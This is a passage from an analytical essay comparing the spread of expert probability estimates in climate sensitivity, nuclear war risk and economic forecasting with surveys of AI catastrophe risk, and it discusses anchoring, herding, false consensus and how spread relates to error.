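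The choice of prior matters even in climate science. Sherwood and Forest report in *Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?* that switching between two priors, both of which had supporters, moved one end of the assessment's range as much as leaving out an entire line of evidence. They add that past studies sometimes drew barely overlapping conclusions from essentially the same data. Such gaps can arise without private evidence, since the researchers could all read the same papers.

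### Why symmetrical disagreement becomes lopsided

The values in the bottom row of the table rise by 1.3°C and then by 3.0°C, although α increases by the same amount each time. *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?* (Roe and Baker, 2007) explains this kind of asymmetry as an unavoidable result of how feedbacks work.

Suppose each degree of warming causes a further f degrees through feedbacks. That extra warming causes feedbacks too, so every initial degree becomes 1 + f + f² + f³ and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − f) as long as f is below 1. If doubled carbon dioxide alone causes 1.2°C of warming, a slightly more precise figure than Hausfather's, then

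sensitivity = 1.2 / (1 − f)

Three scientists who put the feedback factor f at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 get warming of 2°C, 3°C and 6°C. The first and third scientists' values of f are equally far from the second's, but their warming estimates are 1°C lower and 3°C higher. The gaps are uneven even as ratios, since 6 is twice 3 but 3 is only one and a half times 2. A group that is evenly divided about feedbacks will therefore produce a few very high estimates of sensitivity, and an observer who sees only the final numbers may mistake the scientists behind them for extremists.

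Roe and Baker also found that better knowledge of the underlying processes does relatively little to rule out very high values. If a scientist's uncertainty about f follows a bell curve centred on 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.13, the probability of a sensitivity above 4.5°C is 26%. If new research reduces the standard deviation by a quarter, the probability is still about 20%.

Estimates of climate sensitivity have a long tail of high values because the formula divides by 1 − f, and the feedback factor f can approach 1. Arguments about AI that multiply a chain of probabilities produce a long tail of very low estimates instead. In both cases, the formula determines much of the shape of the disagreement.

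### Evidence and anchoring in the 1.5 to 4.5°C range

Separate interviews prevent scientists from influencing one another during a study, but by then they have been reading the same literature for years. In 1979 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, put climate sensitivity between 1.5 and 4.5°C, and that range was very prominent in the literature for most of the past half-century. An article by some of the 2020 assessment's authors, republished by Skeptical Science, traces the range largely to two early climate models, which gave 2°C and 4°C. The committee in effect extended the gap between them by half a degree at each end.

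IPCC reports kept the range almost unchanged. The lower end rose to 2°C in 2007, and the Skeptical Science website later showed the IPCC's likely range as 2 to 4.5°C, but the 2013 report returned the lower end to 1.5°C. The meaning of the range changed more than the numbers. Charney's committee attached no clear probability to it, while the IPCC later gave it at least a 66% chance of containing the true value.

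van der Sluijs, van Eijndhoven and Shackley argued in 1998 that the range owed its stability partly to its usefulness as an anchor. In their view, scientists and policy specialists had an implicit social contract to keep it steady, and its imprecision let each group interpret it in its own way. Lahn, in *Boundary Objects*, describes this as a particularly stable case of a concept that connects scientific research with policymaking. If the argument is right, the agreement among experts partly reflected a need for a common number.

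Morgan and Keith's interviews fit this explanation, since the experts agreed about climate sensitivity, the famous quantity, and disagreed about the obscure one. But they may have agreed about climate sensitivity because scientists had studied it more and knew more about it. Telling the two explanations apart would require an independent measure of how much evidence there was for each quantity.

Besides the ice ages, Schneider cited two other checks on the models. After volcanic eruptions, the lower atmosphere cooled by about as much as models predicted, and the models also reproduced seasonal temperature swings well. He thought these results made an error of a factor of ten unlikely. They support a sensitivity of a few degrees, but they are too coarse to explain why the range should be 1.5 to 4.5°C instead of, say, 1 to 6°C. One analysis of warming since 1856, which CCSP cites, gave a 90%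 range of 1.0 to 9.2°C.

Sherwood and Forest offer a more mundane explanation for why the range lasted so long. The IPCC reviews published work but is not allowed to do new research, so it had limited means of combining conflicting results. Studies of recent warming tended to give lower values than models and studies of ancient climates did. With no agreed way to reconcile them, the IPCC found it easiest to repeat the old range.

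Individual scientists seem to have been more willing than the IPCC to depart from the range. Millner and colleagues found that experts' estimates had risen substantially since Morgan and Keith's interviews, and most of Zickfeld's experts thought the upper limit was too low. CCSP reports a similar difference over aerosols, the small airborne particles that mostly cool the planet. Of 24 experts, 13 put the lower limit of the particles' effect below the IPCC's, and seven put the upper limit above the IPCC's. A published consensus can therefore be narrower or more stable than the opinions of the people whose work it summarises.

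The official range finally narrowed after the 2020 assessment combined the main lines of evidence in one calculation. Its baseline result was a 66% chance that sensitivity lies between 2.6 and 3.9°C. Gavin (2020), in *Climate Sensitivity*, reports a more cautious range of 2.3 to 4.5°C, which allows for other reasonable assumptions and is about 70% wider. In 2021 the IPCC adopted a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C, half as wide as its 2013 range. This shows that the old range was in roughly the right place, although the new one is not independent confirmation because the IPCC relied heavily on the 2020 assessment. Sherwood and Forest attribute the narrowing to both new evidence and the new method.

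Some disagreement remains. Nicholas Lewis used the same basic method with different inputs and priors and got a substantially lower and narrower range. Sherwood and Forest think he used evidence selectively, especially about the pattern of ocean warming. When Lewis (2025) submitted a further critique, Sherwood asked how each disputed choice affected the final result. People who disagree can find out which of their assumptions matter when they share an explicit calculation. Carlsmith's six premises allow a similar comparison for AI risk, but most survey answers do not.

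### What climate scientists thought their colleagues believed

Scientists can also influence one another through their impressions of what colleagues think. Respondents to Stewart and colleagues' survey named the people whose opinions on warming they most respected. Those who trusted the IPCC's range most often named Schneider, while the most sceptical group most often named Richard Lindzen. Trusting different people could make estimates similar within each group and different between groups. Yet no scientist received more than 15 mentions from the 118 respondents, so they did not all follow a single authority.

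In a more direct study, *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts* (2024), Wynes, Davis and colleagues asked IPCC authors what they expected and what they thought the average answer would be. They contacted 909 authors, and 211 replied. The five who guessed their colleagues' answers most accurately could direct $100 to a charity. The questions covered future emissions as well as physics, so they resemble questions about AI risk more than an estimate of climate sensitivity does.

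The median author expected 2.7°C of warming by 2100 and saw a 50% chance of reaching 3°C. That chance differed modestly by field, with a median of 60% among specialists in the effects of climate change and 40% among specialists in reducing emissions, a gap of 0.8 in log-odds. CCSP describes a clearer division in a 1994 study by the economist William Nordhaus, in which natural and social scientists differed systematically about how much damage warming would do.

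Authors who gave high estimates tended to think their colleagues' estimates were high too. The correlation between an author's own answer and their guess at their colleagues' answers was 0.72 for the chance of reaching 3°C and 0.62 for the amount of warming. Wynes and colleagues interpret this as a false-consensus effect, in which people assume that others share their views. Authors at either extreme therefore thought they were closer to the average than they were.

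Conformity could produce the same correlation if authors adjusted their answers to match what they believed their colleagues thought. But their guesses about the average answer varied widely, so they could not all have been conforming to one well-known consensus. At most, each author was conforming to a personal impression of the field, which would do little to bring the group's answers closer together.

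A shared source may have had more influence on the middle of the group. The median answer of 2.7°C matches a published projection of warming under current national policies, and many authors probably knew that figure. Yet the median author also expected net carbon dioxide emissions to reach zero by 2075, a date that fits scenarios with less than 2°C of warming. If the authors took their temperature estimates from the projection, many did not apply its assumptions to their other answers.

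## Expert estimates of nuclear war

Nuclear war is a closer comparison to AI catastrophe than climate sensitivity is, because both would result from human decisions and experts estimate their probability rather than the size of a physical quantity. Experts also have few past cases to draw on. Nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, in 1945, against an enemy that did not know they existed. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), nuclear use has been even remotely plausible in only a handful of crises since then, most famously the 1962 crisis over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

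This record helps specialists think about how a war might start, but it doesn't establish how likely one is. Laplace's rule, applied to the 79 years from 1945 to 2024, gives a 21% chance of at least one wartime use in the following 21 years. But there are no past cases for estimating how often one use would grow into a war that kills millions. The near misses are also ambiguous, since people can read the Cuban missile crisis as proof that leaders will avoid nuclear war or that they almost failed to. Still, the weapons exist and physicists understand their effects, so we might expect nuclear specialists to agree more closely than AI experts.

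### A survey of 110 specialists

The Forecasting Research Institute and Open Nuclear Network, a group that works to reduce nuclear risks, ran the largest survey of nuclear specialists. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked for the probability that by 2045 nuclear weapons will kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period (*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*).

The organisers advertised through professional networks, searched staff pages and lists of report authors, and emailed 514 specialists. To capture a range of opinion, they asked people to nominate two colleagues who would largely agree with them about nuclear risk and two who would largely disagree. Of the 239 people who registered, 171 had the required experience of five years in a relevant field, or two years and a graduate degree. 110 specialists took part, along with 41 superforecasters. The median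 specialist spent about seven and a half hours on this survey and a second one about policy.

The specialists' median was 5%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 1% to 18.5%. The superforecasters' median was 1%, with a middle half from 0.15% to 2.3%. The specialists look far more divided in percentage points, with a standard deviation of 18.4 against 5.3. But in log-odds the middle halves are 3.1 and 2.8 wide, so the members of each group disagreed with each other by about the same amount. Two specialists answered exactly zero, so the specialists' full range in log-odds is infinite.

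The same specialists also estimated the chances of various events before 2030, and their agreement depended heavily on the event.

| Event before 2030 | Median | Middle half | Width, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | 15% to 50% | 1.7 |
| China invades Taiwan | 25% | 10% to 45% | 2.0 |
| Fighting between India and Pakistan kills over 500 people in a year | 20% | 5% to 50% | 2.9 |
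| Somebody deliberately detonates a nuclear weapon, other than in a test | 1% | 0.1% to 10% | 4.7 |
| A nuclear weapon detonates by accident | 1% | 0.01% to 10% | 7.0 |

Specialists can study Iran's nuclear programme, the military balance around Taiwan, and past fighting between India and Pakistan. No nuclear weapon has ever exploded by accident, and the middle half of expert estimates of that risk spans three orders of magnitude. Part of the difference in spread between these questions may come from rough rounding of small probabilities, which also affects the AI surveys.

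### Beliefs and backgrounds behind the estimates

Williams and colleagues found little in the specialists' backgrounds that predicted their estimates. Neither age nor years of experience made a significant difference. People affiliated with governments tended to give lower estimates and people in advocacy organisations higher ones, but the groups were too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

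Beliefs about nuclear strategy did not predict the estimates well either. Specialists who thought deterrence inherently fragile, or thought one nuclear strike would very likely lead to more, had higher median estimates, but again the difference was not significant. Superforecasters who held these views had lower median estimates. Specialists and superforecasters held each view in similar proportions, but their median probabilities differed by a factor of five, so people can evidently agree about deterrence and still give very different probabilities.

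An older survey found a much stronger link. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, analysed answers that 34 people gave in 1997, including 11 specialists in the spread of nuclear weapons. Those who thought deterrence fragile gave higher probabilities of nuclear war. The correlation was 0.55 for the next ten years and 0.77 for the next hundred, so opinions about deterrence accounted for about 30% and 59% of the variance in the forecasts. People who thought deterrence fragile also thought the United States and the Soviet Union had come close to war more often, although the history of the Cold War was available to everyone surveyed.

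The 1997 respondents placed their opinions on a nine-point scale, whereas the 2024 survey sorted people by which of three statements they preferred. That sorting may have hidden a real connection. The 1997 correlation could also be too high because the survey had only 34 respondents.

Williams and colleagues also asked everyone to guess the median specialist's estimate. The least accurate third of the specialists had a median estimate of 25% for their own forecasts, compared with 2% for the most accurate third. This resembles the false-consensus effect among climate experts. The superforecasters guessed the specialists' median more accurately than the specialists did.

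### Workshops in which nobody could announce a number

The Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, ran three one-day workshops in 2024 on crises between the United States and a nuclear-armed adversary. The workshop in Washington was on North Korea, the one in London on Russia, and the one at Stanford on China. Each had 12 to 14 participants, including nuclear specialists, country specialists and skilled forecasters. In all, 36 people took part, and two of them attended more than one workshop, so there were 39 sets of answers.

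Participants received four invented crises, all set in 2029 and each with 25 deaths. In one, North Korea fires missiles at an air base in South Korea that is being prepared to store American nuclear warheads. Participants then considered five thresholds that the crisis might cross:

- Another 100 people die.
- The adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert.
- The adversary uses a nuclear weapon in the region.
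- The United States uses a nuclear weapon.
- The adversary uses a nuclear weapon against a US state.

For each threshold, participants estimated the probability that the crisis would go on to the next one. They could also add probabilities for jumps, such as an adversary going straight from an alert to an attack on a US state. In the first crisis of the day, they wrote down their probabilities for a threshold and then discussed how the crisis might cross it, without announcing any numbers. They could change their answers until they handed them in. The organisers wanted participants to share knowledge without anchoring on one another's estimates.

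These estimates come closer than any survey to directly measuring independent reasoning about an unprecedented catastrophe. Estimates for any single step typically differed by many orders of magnitude. The Carnegie Endowment compared the 85th percentile with the 15th to limit the influence of extreme answers. Even so, estimates of the overall probability of nuclear use differed by many orders of magnitude, and those for an attack on a US state differed by even more.

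In one of the China crises, the highest and lowest estimates of the probability of an attack on a US state were twenty orders of magnitude apart. If the crisis happened once a second, the highest estimate would imply an average wait of about eleven seconds for such an attack, and the lowest a wait of more than 2,000 times the age of the universe. Under the product model, five steps can produce this gap if one person gives each step a probability of about 62% and another gives each about 0.006%. Even answers of 10% and 1% at every step give totals of one in a hundred thousand and one in ten billion.

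The organisers attribute most of this to real disagreement about how escalation works, and much less to the forecasting method. Participants talked about how uncertain they were, but gave numbers that implied considerable confidence. There were sixteen possible routes from the initial crisis to an attack on a US state. On average, participants put a 70% to 75% probability on such an attack coming by the route they thought most likely. Yet they disagreed about which route that was, naming between five and eight for each crisis. In one North Korean case, one participant was almost certain that an attack on a US state would come without any of the intermediate steps, while another was certain that it would follow all of them in order.

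The experts also disagreed about what would happen after the first nuclear weapon exploded. In about two thirds of cases, their estimates implied that a nuclear war was most likely to stop after the adversary's regional use and least likely to reach a US state. The rest implied a different order. One participant in the North Korea workshop expected the four crises to develop quite differently before nuclear use but identically after it, as if the original dispute would no longer matter. Another participant expected nearly the opposite.

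Area of expertise made no difference to the estimates. The organisers admit that the exercise showed where people disagreed about the routes to nuclear war better than it explained why they disagreed so strongly about its overall likelihood.

The method probably contributed more to the spread in estimates than the Carnegie Endowment acknowledges. Some participants struggled with conditional probabilities even after practice. The thresholds had no time limit, and forecasters, who mostly imagined slower crises than nuclear specialists did, said a one-year limit would have lowered their answers. "Nuclear use" included a test outside the adversary's territory, so participants could have been imagining anything from a blast over an empty sea to the destruction of a city. Combining estimates across a chain of steps also produces totals that hardly anyone would give if asked directly. The Carnegie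 Endowment doubts that answers of one in ten billion and one in a quadrillion reflect different beliefs.

The organisers also widened the range by looking for specialists with different views about how likely escalation was. The discussion should have narrowed it, because the participants spent a day talking about how a war might develop and would have shared much of their private evidence. Such gaps still remained, which suggests that they came mainly from different priors and errors, although the participants could not have shared everything they had learned in their careers in one day.

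A published average can conceal all this. Hu, Kamel and Story (2025), in *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk*, combined expert forecasts into a 1.3% chance of a nuclear exchange between the two countries by 2030. They calculated that the chance would rise to 3.4% if the United States deployed nuclear weapons in the region and fall to 1.1% if it did not. The Carnegie Endowment advises against quoting such probabilities to two significant figures, and its China workshop shows why. Averages also depend on which experts are asked. Hu and colleagues' experts gave an 11% chance of a large-scale military conflict across the Taiwan Strait by 2030, while the median specialist in the 2024 survey gave 25% for a Chinese invasion. The questions were worded differently, but the two estimates are 1.0 apart in log-odds.

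### Forecasts whose dates have passed

Unlike most estimates of AI catastrophe, some nuclear forecasts are old enough to check. In 1997, Tetlock and colleagues' respondents estimated the probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. The 1988 round of the same project covered which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not war. In 2005, the US senator Richard Lugar surveyed 79 specialists in non-proliferation and national security about a nuclear attack within five and ten years.

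In March 2022, about two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, eight skilled forecasters estimated the chance that a person in London would die in a nuclear explosion within the next month. Five of them belonged to Samotsvety (2022), a forecasting group with a strong record. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the estimates ranged from 0.000000005% to 0.02%, a factor of four million.

Most of that range came from the two most extreme answers. Without them, the estimates ran from 7 to 61 in a million, less than a factor of nine, and the combined figure was 24 in a million (quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/14/22*, 2022). Samotsvety calculated that, for someone with 50 years left to live, the combined figure meant an expected loss of about ten hours of life, and the full range meant a loss of anywhere from less than a minute to about two days. A Londoner deciding whether to leave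 could ignore the lowest estimate but might act on the highest.

In October 2022, Samotsvety (2022) also gave a 16% chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year. None of the events in the table happened.

| Forecasters | Event | By | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation specialists, 1997, mean | Nuclear weapon used in combat | 2007 | 5% |
| | | 2022 | 11% |
| Other respondents, 1997, mean | Nuclear weapon used in combat | 2007 | 13% |
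| | | 2022 | 18% |
| Lugar survey, 2005, median | Nuclear attack | 2010 | 10% |
| | | 2015 | 20% |
| Eight forecasters, March 2022, combined | Londoner dies in a nuclear explosion | April 2022 | 0.0024% |
| Samotsvety, October 2022 | Russia uses a nuclear weapon in Ukraine | October 2023 | 16% |

The absence of a nuclear attack is only weak evidence that the forecasters were too pessimistic. If the specialists' 5% for 1997 to 2007, the Lugar survey's 20% for 2005 to 2015 and Samotsvety's 16% were all correct, the chance that all three periods would pass without a nuclear attack was 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.84, or 64%, ignoring the two years in which the first two periods overlap. Tetlock and colleagues point out that we have only one run of history, so we cannot tell whether the true risk after 1997 was 5% a year or a billion times smaller. Even at 5% a year, the world had a 28% chance of getting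 through the 25 years after 1997.

The passing of these dates is even weaker evidence of which forecasters were right. The specialists of 1997 scored better than the other respondents on nuclear war because they gave lower probabilities. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the same answers would have scored worse. In the London case, the highest estimate was four million times the lowest, but a month without an explosion was only 1.0002 times as likely on the lowest estimate as on the highest, so it gave almost no evidence of which was closer to the truth.

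We can learn less about spread from the 1997 answers than from the later ones, because respondents could choose only multiples of 10%. The organisers told anyone whose estimate was closer to zero than to 10% to answer zero. A group of specialists who averaged 5% must have included many who answered zero, and we cannot tell whether they meant 4% or one in a million.

### Nuclear and AI estimates on one scale

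The 2024 survey is the best match for the surveys about AI, because it asked many people directly for one overall probability.

| Group | Outcome | Median | Middle half | Width, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear specialists, 2024 | 10 million deaths from nuclear weapons by 2045 | 5% | 1% to 18.5% | 3.1 |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | Same | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% | 2.8 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, no date | 5% | about 1% to 20% | 3.2 |
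| AI safety summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 14% to 50% | 1.8 |

The nuclear specialists and the AI researchers gave answers with the same median and nearly the same quartiles. The equal medians are a coincidence, because the questions are so different. Ten million deaths would be about 0.1% of humanity, while an AI catastrophe of the kind in the survey would affect everyone. The similar spread is informative because the nuclear specialists study weapons that already exist and have eight decades of crises to learn from, yet they disagreed about as much as AI researchers who were asked about technology that nobody had built.

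Anyone who dismisses the AI estimates because of their spread should therefore dismiss the nuclear ones too. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this, since their main complaints about AI forecasts also apply to forecasts of nuclear war.

The summit attendees are more comparable to the nuclear specialists than the AI researchers are, because they also work on the danger they were asked about. But their answers were much closer together than the nuclear specialists' were. The widths differ by 1.3, and the sampling error is only about 0.3 for each group.

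Different time horizons do not explain this. If each nuclear specialist believes the risk is the same every year, extending their forecasts from 2045 to 2100 would move the middle half from 1–18.5% to about 4–52%, and its width in log-odds would rise from 3.1 to 3.4. The upper end would almost match the summit attendees' 50%, but the lower end would be far below their 14%. The difference in outcome probably does not explain it either. If the nuclear question had been about extinction, specialists would also have had to judge whether anyone could survive the aftermath, and another uncertain step usually widens the spread.

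### Whether nuclear specialists are self-selected for concern

If people take up nuclear policy because they already fear nuclear war, specialists' estimates are a poor model of what an unselected group would say. The evidence for this selection effect is mixed. In the 2024 survey, the specialists' median was 5%, five times the superforecasters' median but half the 10% median among 401 members of the public. The public is a doubtful standard, since the institute recruited these respondents through advertisements aimed at people interested in world news and similar topics, and public estimates of small risks can change enormously with the wording of the question.

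Two other comparisons count against strong selection for concern. In 1997, the proliferation specialists gave lower estimates of nuclear war within ten years than the other respondents did, and almost identical estimates for 50 and 100 years. In the Carnegie workshops, nuclear specialists were no more pessimistic than the other participants, but estimates varied so widely that only a very large difference would have been visible.

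Selection could also happen later, if people who come to think the risk is small leave the field. The most experienced specialists should then give the highest estimates, but Williams and colleagues found no relationship between experience and estimates. This doesn't rule out this kind of selection, because experience might also make people less worried and cancel the effect.

The survey may have missed some of the less worried specialists. Most participants worked at universities and think tanks, and few worked in government, where estimates tended to be lower. Someone who believes deterrence makes nuclear war very unlikely can still spend a career on nuclear weapons as a military planner, diplomat or strategist, but someone who thinks AI poses almost no danger has little reason to work on AI safety. Even in this sample, at least a quarter of the nuclear specialists put the risk at 1% or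 less, while none of the summit attendees who made their answers public gave an estimate below 5%.

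## Economic forecasts, where spread can be checked against outcomes

Economists and stock analysts can soon check their forecasts, because companies publish their earnings every year and governments publish growth figures a few weeks after each quarter ends. With thousands of these results, we can compare how far the forecasts were from one another with how far they were from the actual figures.

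To make the comparison, we can write each forecast as a sum:

forecast = truth + shared error + own error

Like the mistake in the book that a hundred people read separately, the shared error doesn't affect the spread. Let b be its typical size (its standard deviation). Forecasters' own errors average zero, are unrelated to one another and have a typical size of s, which is also the spread. Each person's total error includes both parts, so

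one forecaster's typical error / spread = √(1 + b²/s²)

If forecasters share no error, this ratio is 1. *How does informational heterogeneity affect the quality of forecasts?* (Gualdi and De Martino, 2009) uses that value as the benchmark for independent financial analysts. If the ratio is 5, about 96% of the variance in a typical forecaster's error comes from error they all share.

The benchmark is lower for the error of a group's average forecast, because individual errors partly cancel out. If n forecasters share no error, their average should miss by only 1/√n of the spread, or 0.3 of the spread for eleven forecasters.

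### Company earnings

Guedj and Bouchaud (2005), in *Experts' earning forecasts*, studied forecasts of annual earnings per share from 1987 to 2004 for 1,663 American companies, 445 in the European Union, 402 in Japan and 302 in Britain. On average, about eleven analysts followed each American company. They found that the error of the analysts' average forecast was 3 to 10 times the spread between analysts. The ratios they list for separate markets are mostly higher, at about 7 for the European Union, 10 for large American companies in the S&P index, 20 for Britain and Japan, and 40 for all the American companies together.

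Guedj and Bouchaud compare these ratios with a benchmark of 1, which understates how unusual they are. About 16 analysts followed each S&P company, so independent errors would give a ratio of about 0.25. The observed ratio of 10 is forty times as large.

The analysts' earnings forecasts were also too high, by an average of 60% a year before the results and 10% a month before, although this general bias was small compared with their errors on individual companies. A year ahead, their forecasts were slightly less accurate than simply assuming that earnings would stay the same.

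Spread still predicted error to some extent. For S&P companies, the correlation between the analysts' disagreement and the size of their error was 0.46. Even when the analysts agreed perfectly, their average forecast was usually wrong. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, found an even weaker link in *Business Week*'s yearly forecasts of American growth from 1972 to 2004. For each extra percentage point of error in the average forecast, the spread was only about a tenth of a point wider.

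### Herding and shared ignorance

Guedj and Bouchaud conclude that only copying can explain such high ratios. They argue that the forecasts would have been more accurate if analysts had agreed because they all had good information. In *Phase coexistence in a forecasting game* (2006), Curty and Marsili show that copying could be enough to produce high ratios. In their model, each forecaster either looks for information or copies a sample of other forecasters. Copying works well while few people do it, so nearly everyone starts copying, and the group is then right only about as often as one informed person. The model produces ratios of 5 to 10.

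However, analysts who never saw one another's forecasts could produce the same ratios if they all relied on the same poor information. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, everyone starts from the same public expectation and also receives a private signal. An honest forecast is a weighted average of the two, with more weight on whichever is more precise. If q is the precision of a private signal divided by the precision of the public expectation, then for a large group of honest forecasters

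error of the average / spread = 1/√q

The ratio is 10 when each private signal is a hundredth as informative as the public information. Private signals this weak are plausible for analysts who read the same company accounts, and they fit the analysts' failure to beat the no-change forecast.

To tell herding from shared ignorance, we have to look at the direction of each analyst's error. Suppose the consensus forecast is $1.00 a share and an analyst's evidence supports $1.20. An analyst who herds might say $1.10, which will usually be too low, while one who exaggerates might say $1.30, which will usually be too high. In 2006, Dan Bernhardt, Murillo Campello and Edward Kutsoati built a test on this idea by calculating how often forecasts above the consensus were too high and forecasts below it were too low. For honest forecasters, the average of these two rates should be 50%. An unexpected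 recession makes nearly all forecasts too high, which raises one rate and lowers the other, so the average stays about the same. Herding pushes both rates below 50%, and exaggeration pushes both above it.

They found that analysts exaggerated their differences. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite this study and another as evidence that forecasters put too much weight on their private information. But Gualdi and De Martino cite a different test, also from 2006, in which about 75% of analysts tended to herd and about 10% did the opposite. So researchers have not settled how common herding is among analysts. A group can also have a high ratio of error to spread even while its members exaggerate their differences.

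### Incentives to conform and to stand out

Ottaviani and Sørensen show that career concerns can move forecasts closer together or further apart, depending on how clients and employers judge forecasters.

Suppose everyone expects the economy to grow by 2%, but one forecaster's private evidence points to 4%. If the two deserve equal weight, the honest forecast is 3%, and a client who trusts it can infer that the private evidence pointed to 4%. The forecaster thinks 3% is the most likely outcome, and so would look better informed if the client inferred that the evidence pointed to 3%. A forecast of 2.5% would lead the client to infer this, so the forecaster has a reason to give it. If everyone did the same, the spread of the forecasts would halve. But clients who understood the incentive would stop taking forecasts at face value. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that forecasts would then become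 vaguer, without a consistent bias towards the consensus.

A contest has the opposite effect. The *Wall Street Journal* ranks economic forecasters and writes about the most accurate one. Forecasters who stay close to the consensus must share the credit with many others if they are right, so they may do better with a more unusual forecast, even if it is slightly less likely to be right. In the same example, Ottaviani and Sørensen's formula gives a forecast of 3.24%, and the spread is 24% wider than with honest forecasts. If private evidence were worth a hundredth as much as public information, the contest would make the spread nearly ten times as wide.

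Forecasters who know how skilled they are also have a reason to exaggerate how far they differ from the consensus, because skilled forecasters' views differ more from it. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite a finding that older forecasters differ more from the consensus. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani ran a laboratory experiment, reported in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, and found that people whose reputation depended on seeming well informed were more truthful when the outcome was more uncertain.

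People who publish estimates of AI catastrophe may face similar incentives, since a figure of 99% attracts more attention than one of 12%. But in these models, an outcome eventually shows who was right. Without an outcome, an estimator's reputation depends entirely on what other people think of the estimate.

### Election polls

The ratio of error to spread can't show whether forecasts are too close together unless we know how large people's own errors should be. For election polls we do know, at least roughly, because each pollster questions a different random sample. If a party has half the vote and a poll has 1,000 respondents, the standard deviation of its result is

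√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) = 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points

The middle half of such polls should span about 2.1 points, even if every pollster uses the same flawless method. The standard deviation of the gap between two parties is 3.2 points, twice that of one party's share.

Polls before the Australian election of May 2019 were much closer together than random sampling would be expected to make them. Sixteen polls during the campaign all put the Labor Party at 51% or 52% of the vote between the two main sides. Even if Labor's true support was 51.5%, a poll of 1,000 people would round to one of those figures only 47% of the time. The chance of all sixteen doing so is about 1 in 160,000. The astronomer Brian Schmidt, using the polls' sample sizes, put the odds against such a narrow range at more than 100,000 to 1.

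Labor received 48.5% and lost. The polls had missed by about three points, at least six times their standard deviation. A later review by the polling industry found that the samples included too many people who were well educated or interested in politics. It could not rule out herding. Unrepresentative samples explain why the polls were wrong but not why they were so close together, because random sampling should still have scattered the results. Some pollsters legitimately reduce sampling error by adjusting their samples to match how people voted last time, so 1.6 points is not a strict minimum.

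For AI estimates, the nearest equivalent to sampling error is the noise from changes of mood and different readings of the question. The earlier guesses about these two sources imply a standard deviation of about 0.9 in log-odds. The 2026 summit attendees' estimates had a standard deviation of about 1.3, so they were not suspiciously close together by this benchmark. But the benchmark rests on guesses, so it is much weaker than a poll's sampling error, which can be calculated from the number of respondents.

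### The probability that the economy will shrink

The most direct comparison with estimates of AI catastrophe comes from economists who give probabilities of a bad event. The Philadelphia Fed's *Survey of Professional Forecasters* began in 1968. Every quarter, its organisers ask for the probability that inflation-adjusted American output will fall, separately for the current quarter and each of the next four. They publish each person's answers under an identification number instead of a name, which should reduce the incentive to impress clients.

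The Philadelphia Fed's *Forecasters See Lower Growth in 2026* (2026) gives the results of the May round, in which 24 forecasters answered this question.

| Stated chance of a fall in output | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 | April–June 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | 11 | 4 | 4 |
| 11% to 20% | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| 21% to 30% | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| 31% to 40% | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 41% to 50% | 1 | 1 | 2 |
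| 71% to 80% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Median | 15% | 20% | 22.9% |
| Mean | 17.9% | 25.1% | 23.0% |

For April to June 2027, the middle half of the forecasters' answers lay between 11% and 30%, a range at most 1.2 wide in log-odds. For July to September 2026, it was at most 1.7 wide. We can't tell how wide it was for the quarter already under way, because the 11 forecasters who gave 10% or less could have meant anything from 10% to zero. By comparison, the middle half of AI researchers' answers in 2023 was 3.2 wide, and that of the summit attendees was 1.8.

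We should expect economists to agree more closely than AI experts. The American economy has shrunk in dozens of quarters since the Second World War, so forecasters can start from a known frequency. They also respond to the same news. Jacobs (2026), in *Examining the Beliefs of Professional Forecasters*, found that the unemployment rate and the interest rate on three-month government debt most influenced how members of this panel revised their short-term forecasts. According to the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), the mean probability that the economy would shrink in July to September dropped from 25.1% in May to 13.3% in August.

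The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.2% in that quarter, according to Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026). The median forecast had been 2.2% in May and 2.5% in August. Morningstar's *3Q GDP Growth Seen Higher* (2026) reports a consensus of 3.1% among 23 forecasters just before the first official figure came out. That figure was about 3.3%, close to the consensus, but government statisticians then revised it up by 0.9 points. The revision added the same amount to every forecaster's error, whether or not they had copied one another.

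### Disagreement about distant years

Economists disagree most when they forecast furthest ahead. *Why do forecasters disagree?* (Patton and Timmermann, 2010) studied monthly forecasts of American growth and inflation from 1991 to 2008. An average of 26 forecasters predicted each year's figures up to 24 times, starting two years before the year ended.

| Months before the end of the year | Standard deviation of growth forecasts, points | Standard deviation of inflation forecasts, points |
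|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 12 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

This pattern helps separate differences in news from differences in priors. News about the economy today is little help in predicting growth two years from now, because less than a third of its effect remains by then. If forecasters differed only in the news they had, their long-range forecasts would be close to the same long-run average. Instead, the spread levelled off at about 0.4 points for growth. Patton and Timmermann conclude that forecasters have different beliefs about the long-run average or use different models to estimate it. They can't distinguish between the two explanations with their data.

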